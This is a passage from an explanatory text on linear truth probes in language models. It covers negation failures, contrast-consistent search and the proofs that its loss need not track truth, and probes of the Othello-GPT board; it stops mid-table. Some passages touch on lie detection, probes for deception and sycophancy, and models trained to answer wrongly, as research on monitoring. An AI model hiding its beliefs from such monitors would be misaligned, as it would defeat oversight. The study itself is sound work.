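Marks and Tegmark suggested that a direction that appears to track truth might instead track close association. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a direction for close association would score both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" highly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that a model's activations contain two directions, a general one and a polarity-dependent one. The general direction would separate true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the polarity-dependent direction would work on affirmative sentences but give reversed results on negated ones.

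Let T be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let P be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction then follows T, and the polarity-dependent direction follows T × P:

| Sentence | T | P | T × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

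Suppose a probe's score mixes the two:

score = a × T + b × T × P

On affirmative sentences P is 1, so the score is (a + b) × T, and on negated sentences it is (a − b) × T. With a = 1 and b = 3, true affirmative sentences score 4 and false ones −4, so the AUROC is 1. But true negated sentences score −2 and false ones 2, so the AUROC is 0. Testing more affirmative sentences can't separate a from b, because their scores depend only on the sum a + b.

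In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe on 1,116 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on 478 others. From layer 4 onwards, the AUROC was nearly perfect. When they tested the same probes on negated sentences, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones.

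Held-out accuracy on ordinary city sentences doesn't reveal this failure, because it is just as high at the layers where the probe fails as at those where it works. To find the cause, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of the two directions accounts for. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was falling. The two-direction picture thus seems to describe a transition in the middle of the network rather than a fixed arrangement.

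The early layers may have already matched the city to its country but not yet taken "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues say instead that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, a surface feature. But polarity is the same for all affirmative sentences, so it could not separate the true ones from the false ones. T × P does separate them, because it represents whether the city and the country belong together, and that takes geographical knowledge.

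This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read from the last nine of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers, where the general direction should dominate if that model works in the same way. They also used a more complex probe, more varied sentences and the activation just before the full stop, any of which may have contributed.

### Harder sentences and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues then made the truth of a sentence harder to work out without requiring any new knowledge. They used the same kind of city facts in sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on plain city sentences still worked well on negated sentences and on pairs joined by "and". It also worked well on lists of two cities, which only require checking whether both are in the country. On lists of five cities,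 its AUROC fell sharply.

A probe trained on these longer lists reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, so the activations did contain some information about them. But a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists, so the direction that works for easy lists differs from the one that works for hard lists. Probes trained on each length showed that almost all of the decline comes with the third city, when the model has to count rather than just check whether every city fits.

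Sums gave a similar result. The truth of "37 + 15 = 52" became readable only in later layers, and a probe trained on one-operation sums did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. But a probe trained on the simplest sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple types of city sentence. Sums and city sentences share almost no wording, so this is good evidence that one direction separates true from false for easy claims of very different kinds.

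The failures on difficult claims are harder to interpret. If the model cannot count the cities correctly, a direction that represents what the model treats as true should not always match the labels. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's answers, so their results can't show whether the direction stopped working or the model had the wrong answer. The harder sentences were also longer, which may have contributed to the failures.

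The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes. For simple city sentences, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and at some layers the old probes did much worse when the question was added. Other wordings of the question gave directions close to one another. With a question in the prompt, transfer from simple sums to simple city sentences improved from 0.96 to 1.00.

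Two controls suggest that the combination of a question and a cue to answer matters. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" left the directions close to those for bare sentences. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." and keeping "Answer:" moved the directions less than the full prompt did, and transfer between tasks looked much as it did for bare sentences. A direction found while a model reads a sentence may therefore be the wrong one to monitor when the model judges whether that sentence is true.

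All these results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The difficulty with longer lists appeared in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, but the effect of the prompt varied. Prompting with a question mainly improved transfer from sums to simple city sentences in the Llama models, and transfer from the counting tasks in Google's Gemma models.

### What else "true" could mean

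A probe that works with negations, in a suitable layer and with a fixed prompt, could still stand for something other than truth. Several interpretations agree on ordinary facts, and the table shows what each would predict for different kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | True | Probable as text | Widely believed | Believed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
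| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A popular misconception | No | Often | Yes | Perhaps |
| A falsehood that only the model has learned | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two negated sentences separate "probable as text" from the rest, as the negated statements about cities and translations do in the data. Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these can learn likelihood but not truth, so its accuracy on the factual datasets shows how well likelihood alone separates true statements from false ones.

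The other three interpretations agree on the first four rows, which is almost unavoidable given how researchers choose their facts. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements that their models very probably understand. This was sensible because they wanted to study how the models represent truth, not how much they know. But if everyone accepts a statement and the model knows it, "true", "widely believed" and "believed by the model" all get the same label.

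Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no labelled dataset can remove this problem completely. Researchers can't label "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices" as true or false, so they leave such sentences out. In the rest, truth coincides or nearly coincides with being easy to verify online, socially acceptable to say, and accepted by scientists. Mistaken labels can also favour a rival concept. The scientific facts in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. With enough labels like this, a direction for "widely believed" would score higher than one for "true".

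Misconceptions can help distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "widely believed", provided that experts agree on the answer. The first should give a misconception a low score, and the second a high one. But language models learn from what people write, so a model may have learned the misconception too. A high score would then fit "believed by the model" equally well.

To test whether a probe detects a model's beliefs, researchers need sentences that the model gets wrong and independent evidence of what it believes. Azaria and Mitchell had only the sentences. They generated 245 statements with OPT, always choosing the most probable next word, and human judges found 48.6% of them true. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%, or 71% with a better cut-off. With the original cut-off, it classified about 70% of the statements as true, and they suspected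 that it might be accepting anything plausible.

OPT may not believe everything it writes, so a belief direction wouldn't necessarily classify all 245 of its statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model writes one word at a time and can't go back. After "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of", it has no correct way to finish, because the town is in the kingdom of Morocco. The model might then write "Niger" and still have activations that represent the sentence as false. Without other evidence of what OPT believes, we can't tell from the 245 statements whether the probe tracks truth, belief or plausibility.

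A more direct test is to give the model a false belief, for example by training it on many documents that all assert the same invented fact. A high score for that fact would then count strongly against "true" and "widely believed". A low score would be harder to interpret, since the model might have learned to repeat the claim without coming to represent it as it represents other facts. (The vault thought experiment considers models trained to answer wrongly in some contexts.)

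Training on labels also pushes a probe to predict what is true rather than what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not what he believes. A probe can likewise use a model's activations to produce correct answers that the model doesn't believe. This hardly matters for filtering out false statements, but a lie detector has to compare what the model says with what it believes.

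Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave "Harry Potter is real" a score of 0.002 and "Harry Potter is fictional" a score of 0.93. Both sentences are about the actual world, whereas "Harry Potter went to Hogwarts" is true only within the stories. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Poulis and colleagues, propose that models encode truth at several levels of generality, and that a direction that works for one type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) may fail for another. Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that putting a premise before a sentence can shift its score on a truth direction, so some of these directions may partly represent whether a sentence fits the preceding text.

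Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether a probe should have only two possible answers and propose one with more than two classes, combined with a statistical method for handling its uncertainty. A yes-or-no probe has to label every sentence true or false, including sentences about towns that don't exist or people absent from the model's training data. A third class would remove that requirement, but it would not separate truth from belief.

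### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what it would take for part of a model's activations to count as something like a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it asks | What labelled facts can test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | All of it, but only for settled questions |
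| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings | Much of it, if the facts include such sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for every subject | Only subjects with settled answers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Nothing |

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false ones, but found that too difficult to test. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and turns to less obvious matters, such as monetary policy, later.

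Uniformity means that the direction and its sign stay the same from one subject to another. The number comparisons in Llama-2-13B fail this requirement, because true and false sentences separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the right place to look might vary, as long as researchers can predict it. For example, if more complicated sentences always needed a later layer, a method that accounted for this would still be uniform. Truth appears late for sums and long lists, which might fit such a rule. The failure to transfer from two cities to five is harder to fit to one, because it occurs within a single layer.

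Showing that a model uses a truth direction requires intervening on it. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true while changing the activations along the truth direction they had found, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use the direction, though mainly for answering "true or false". Herrmann and Levinstein would like a belief to affect other behaviour too. They imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become less likely to choose the umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that such tests are difficult to design in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims, and a model that aimed to deceive people would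 also benefit from true beliefs.

A probe's accuracy does not reliably show how much its direction affects the model's output. In the larger Llama-2 models, the mass-mean direction and logistic regression classify statements with similar accuracy, but Marks and Tegmark found that the mass-mean direction had more effect on the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on three other properties in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting the property and the mass-mean direction was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, which is deferring to a user's mistaken belief, the results were reversed. The best layer for changing behaviour was sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

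The first probes failed the coherence requirement when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to sentences. Coherence also requires a probe to give the same score to rephrasings, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers need to know the right answers to check accuracy, but not to check coherence. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that believes it is even should not also believe it is odd. Researchers can therefore search for a truth direction without labels, as the next case attempts to do.

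## Truth without labels: logical consistency that any yes-or-no feature satisfies

Supervised truth probes need labels, and people can't label questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed instead training a probe on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They hoped this would recover knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false, for example because the model imitates common misconceptions.

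### How the search works

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), researchers give the model two texts for each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations at the last token of each. To remove the most obvious difference between the two, the final word, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

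A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", training looks for the direction that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it without distinguishing anything. The second term therefore rewards confidence, by penalising every pair in which neither number is close to 0. Neither term is enough by itself, as a few cases show:

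| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The researchers answer a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The method uses known facts only afterwards, to check the answers and to decide whether a high number means "true" or "false", which the loss doesn't determine. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. With 400 test questions, that raises the expected score for random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

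### Why it looked like truth

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

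Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of direct answers by UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix itself, rather than the falsity of its answers, may have caused the drop, since they saw similar effects when the answers in the prefix were correct. Probes trained on Amazon reviews also transferred to other tasks, with an average accuracy of 71.8%.

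They interpreted the direction as truth because they expected few other features in a language model to be consistent in this way. This seems plausible at first, because the two texts in a pair differ by only one word. A direction for long sentences or a formal style should therefore give both texts nearly the same score, rather than a high score to one and a low score to the other.

### One question and an arbitrary feature

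Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question and call its value h, which is 1 or 0. Now imagine a probe that gives h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its two terms are

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

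The second is zero because either h or 1 − h must be 0. The averaged answer is h itself.

Suppose h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Is Paris in France?" has 15 letters, so h is 0. The probe gives 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", which corresponds to complete confidence that Paris is not in France. Its loss is still zero, the lowest possible. The earlier intuition fails because the probe's score can depend on a combination of the feature and the final word, and that combination changes between the two texts.

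Real probes never give exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect ones. It uses a symmetric confidence term, which also counts numbers close to 1 as confident. Replacing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer from yes to no but leaves both terms of the loss the same. Reversing a trained probe's answers on any chosen questions therefore gives a different classifier with an identical loss.

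Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or even that such a probe could be linear. A direction that works on new questions can only use information that is linearly available in the activations, and the parity of the letter count probably isn't. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right that few features in actual networks pass the test, but logic alone is no reason to believe it.

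### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then ran CCS on three models, repeating each experiment with 50 random starting points. They compared it with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

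In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS had all classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so from only some starting points, but many of the resulting probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information about whether a review was positive.

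Opinions, unlike random words at the end of a text, are common in ordinary datasets. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods again failed to identify the review's sentiment and learned Alice's opinion instead. With a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, this happened only after Alice had repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than representing her beliefs.

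The third experiment avoids this ambiguity because Alice never states an opinion about the text. The task was to choose the topic of a passage, and worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies and did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Neither T5 model showed the effect clearly.

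In the last experiment, they added no distracting text and varied only the instructions. On questions about common misconceptions, probes built from Chinchilla's activations were more accurate when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it said a fictional Professor Smith was giving them. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

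CCS agreed with the known facts on the ordinary film reviews, but the same procedure found something else when a more prominent feature was added to those reviews. The original agreement depended on truth being the most prominent difference between the two texts in those datasets. Testing more reviews with ordinary prompts could not have revealed this.

### Why prominence decides

Burns and colleagues had already found that the direction from PCA, which does not use logical consistency, averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. They saw this as a sign that truth is prominent in language models. It also suggests that the consistency condition contributes little.

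Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by training probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100% accuracy, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. This is because outputs close to 0 or 1 require large scores, which a direction can produce most easily where the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe towards whatever varies most.

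They suggest asking for *relative* consistency instead. Along the right direction, the sum of the two texts' scores should be small relative to how much scores vary along that direction in general. This version has an exact solution, which ranks all directions and doesn't depend on a random start. It is about as accurate as a typical CCS probe, but the ranking also gives a way to check the pairs. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in one respect, but if several do, CCS may find any of them.

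The problem also appears without any inserted words in COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. The typical CCS probe scored only 55% on it. Two directions stood out, and when Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first, they found that it followed sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy. The ranking identified both candidates, but people had to read examples and use labels to tell which was which.

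### Removing the distraction

If the trouble comes from prominent distractions, researchers could try to remove them before training. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so its own contribution cancels when we compare them. Trouble arises if the network also has a feature for the combination of the added word and the answer. Suppose one number in the activations behaves like this:

| End of the text | Original value | After the usual normalisation | After normalising each group |
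|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. Banana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No. Banana | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes. Shed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No. Shed | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 2 for both the "Yes" and the "No" texts, so the usual normalisation subtracts 2 from every value. The remaining values have opposite signs within each pair and satisfy CCS perfectly, even though they track "Banana". Subtracting separate averages for the Banana and Shed texts removes this pattern.

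Researchers don't know the distractions in advance, so Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, find the groups automatically. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel truth, since one text is true and the other false, but keep whatever the texts share. An algorithm then sorts the pairs into clusters by these averages, and the researchers normalise each cluster separately. With the model Mistral-7B, the average accuracies were:

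| Experiment | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Common misconceptions, Professor Smith | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering recovers much of the lost accuracy in the first two experiments, but it doesn't remove the difference between prompts. Laurito and colleagues state that it can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They also found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues did. With Mistral, most CCS probes fell to chance on the reviews when Alice gave her opinion, but only a few tracked her opinion. The result with the anti-capitalist Alice did not replicate on any of the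 three models they tried, and ordinary CCS remained accurate on all three. How easily a character's view distracts CCS from the truth evidently varies from model to model.

### Asking for more coherence

A later approach drops the probe and looks for a coherent set of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the labels that maximise

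score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − number of contradictions

where P is the language model's own prediction when it sees the other questions and labels as examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Labels that follow one familiar concept, such as mathematical correctness, make each other easy to predict. The logical part contains only simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS and with training on labels from outside, in per cent:

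| Task | CCS, best layer | Coherent labels | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Logical consistency again accounts for little of these large improvements. It mainly prevents trivial solutions, such as giving every item the same label. The model's existing tendencies determine which concept the labels follow. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generated the data. The method also produces labels rather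 than a direction, so its success is not evidence that any particular direction represents "true".

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods on data with competing features. They replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt had a character agree with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the performance of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered performance by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

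They also found that CCS did worse when every solution in its training data was correct, which a researcher can't check without labels. All the methods that used no labels for the task were about as confident on political value judgements as on maths. Combining many probes and adding labelled data from an easier task each helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures would go unnoticed in real use, because the methods are most useful where nobody has the answers to check them against.

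### What more logical rules would leave

CCS uses only the rule for negation, so an obvious improvement is to add other logical rules. Three unrelated claims A, B and C, their negations, and the combinations "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" make nine sentences, which can be labelled true or false in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The rule for negation leaves 64 of these, because each negation must have the opposite label to its claim. Adding the rule for "and" leaves 8, because the labels of A, B and C then determine the rest.

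If a feature labels sentences at random, as "Banana" did, and satisfies the negations, it has only a 1 in 8 chance of also satisfying the three combinations. With more combinations, the chance soon becomes negligible. Burns and colleagues noted that the rule for "and" can also show which end of the scale means "true". If a probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is false, so "both are true" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

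However, no further rule of logic reduces the 8 to 1, because each is a complete and consistent set of answers about A, B and C. Only one is correct. Rules that link claims, such as "if A then B", would remove some of the 8, but someone has to know that the link holds.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) encountered this problem with harmful stereotypes. They require consistency across four texts: a harmful statement and its safe counterpart, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". One pattern they describe accepts every safe statement and rejects every harmful one, and they class the reverse pattern as equally consistent.

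Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to contain many such viewpoints. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs may be roughly as consistent as the truth. The viewpoint of a human observer, as in the vault thought experiment, is a particularly awkward case. Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues answer that the list is unlikely to be short. Even with a short list, researchers would need questions on which the viewpoints disagree, along with either the right answers or independent evidence of what the model believes.

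## The Othello board: facts that are complete, backed by interventions

Truth probes are hard to check because people have to choose and label the sentences, and on difficult questions nobody knows the answers. In a board game, a short program can compute the right label for every square in every position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board.

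Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. Black moves first and can choose C5, D6, E3 or F4. A disc on C5, for example, traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board from that list requires tracking every flip.

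### A network trained on moves alone

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation. Its input is a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can move. The training data contained no boards, rules, or information about which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

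The first choice of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That version chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on move lists it had not seen.

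They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer, in per cent:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. Probes on the untrained network do better because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players made.

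*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe with a hidden layer, rather than the network, computed the board. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this. But training might have arranged the moves so that the probe could compute the flips more easily. Success with the linear probe could have settled the matter, but that probe did poorly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

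### Changing the board and checking the moves

An intervention can test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probe reads from its activations. If the network works out legal moves from this board, then editing the board in the activations, while leaving the list of moves unchanged, should change its predictions to match. If the network doesn't use the information that the probe reads, its predictions should stay the same.

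The opening position shows how specific this test is. Suppose we change D5 from white to black, leaving E4 as the only white disc. C5 and D6 become illegal because both depended on trapping D5. E3 and F4 stay legal, and F3 becomes legal because it traps E4 diagonally against D5. We compare these three legal moves with the network's top three predictions. If those are still C5, D6 and E3, they include two illegal moves and omit two legal ones, for a total of four errors.

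For the edits, Li and colleagues kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the activation x in small steps, until the probe reported the new colour for the chosen square:

new x = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

Here α is the step size, and the error measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers also use unedited activations and can partly undo the change.

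On 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the predictions before the edit had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. (The edited opening position is also unreachable, since every move adds a disc.)

The unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because the network can't have memorised which moves go with a board that never occurs. General damage to the activations would also be unlikely to produce the right set of new moves. In the case on maps, a list of countries and a map both predicted the same result when researchers moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. For Othello, it is much harder to think of a rival explanation that predicts the same moves on 2,000 edited boards, although the next case shows that interventions can also mislead.

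### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The highest accuracies at any layer, in per cent, were:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
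| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | With a hidden layer | 98.7 |
| Mine, opponent's, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

So the network does represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose disc it is rather than its colour. The first move of a game shows how the two codings are related:

| Square | Colour at the start | Black to move | Colour after C5 | White to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
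| C5 | Empty | Empty | Black | Opponent's |
| D4 | Black | Mine | Black | Opponent's |
| D5 | White | Opponent's | Black | Opponent's |
| E4 | White | Opponent's | White | Mine |
| E5 | Black | Mine | Black | Opponent's |

D5 changes colour but remains the opponent's, while D4 stays black but goes from "mine" to "opponent's". Both sets of labels are correct. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "opponent's". Then

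m = c × p and c = m × p

The second equation follows from the first because p × p is always 1. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can therefore convert either set of labels into the other without error, and collecting more board positions would never favour one set over the other.

If the activations store m and p as two separate numbers, a linear probe can read "mine" directly but can't read colour. Black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them, as in the part-of-speech case. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by, in effect, multiplying the two numbers. This coding matches all three accuracies. If the activations stored c and p instead, the linear probe would succeed on "black" and fail on "mine".

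Edits gave further support. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine", "opponent's" or "empty" at each layer. This lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the step-by-step method. In a new test that erased discs, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. A successful edit in a single position doesn't favour either coding, because changing a disc's colour also changes whether it is "mine" or "opponent's". But across positions, the same "mine" vector has to make a disc black when black is to move and white when white is to move, which a vector for a fixed colour would not do.

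This coding also suits the rules of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that stores "mine" can therefore use the same procedure for both players. The paper replicated the result, and even a single-layer version of the network had a linear representation of this kind.

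The choice still depends partly on a preference for simple descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that an invertible translation can redescribe a system in different variables. Both descriptions give the same effects for every intervention, as long as we translate the interventions too. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravitation. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since "black" and "white" had seemed the obvious labels to people.

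### The board without any flips

Garg computed a floor for this study from the list of moves. The richest version uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but never simulates a flip, so it amounts to the board as it would look if discs kept their original colour. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. He also trained his own probes:

| Labels and probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
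|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty: linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty: with a hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
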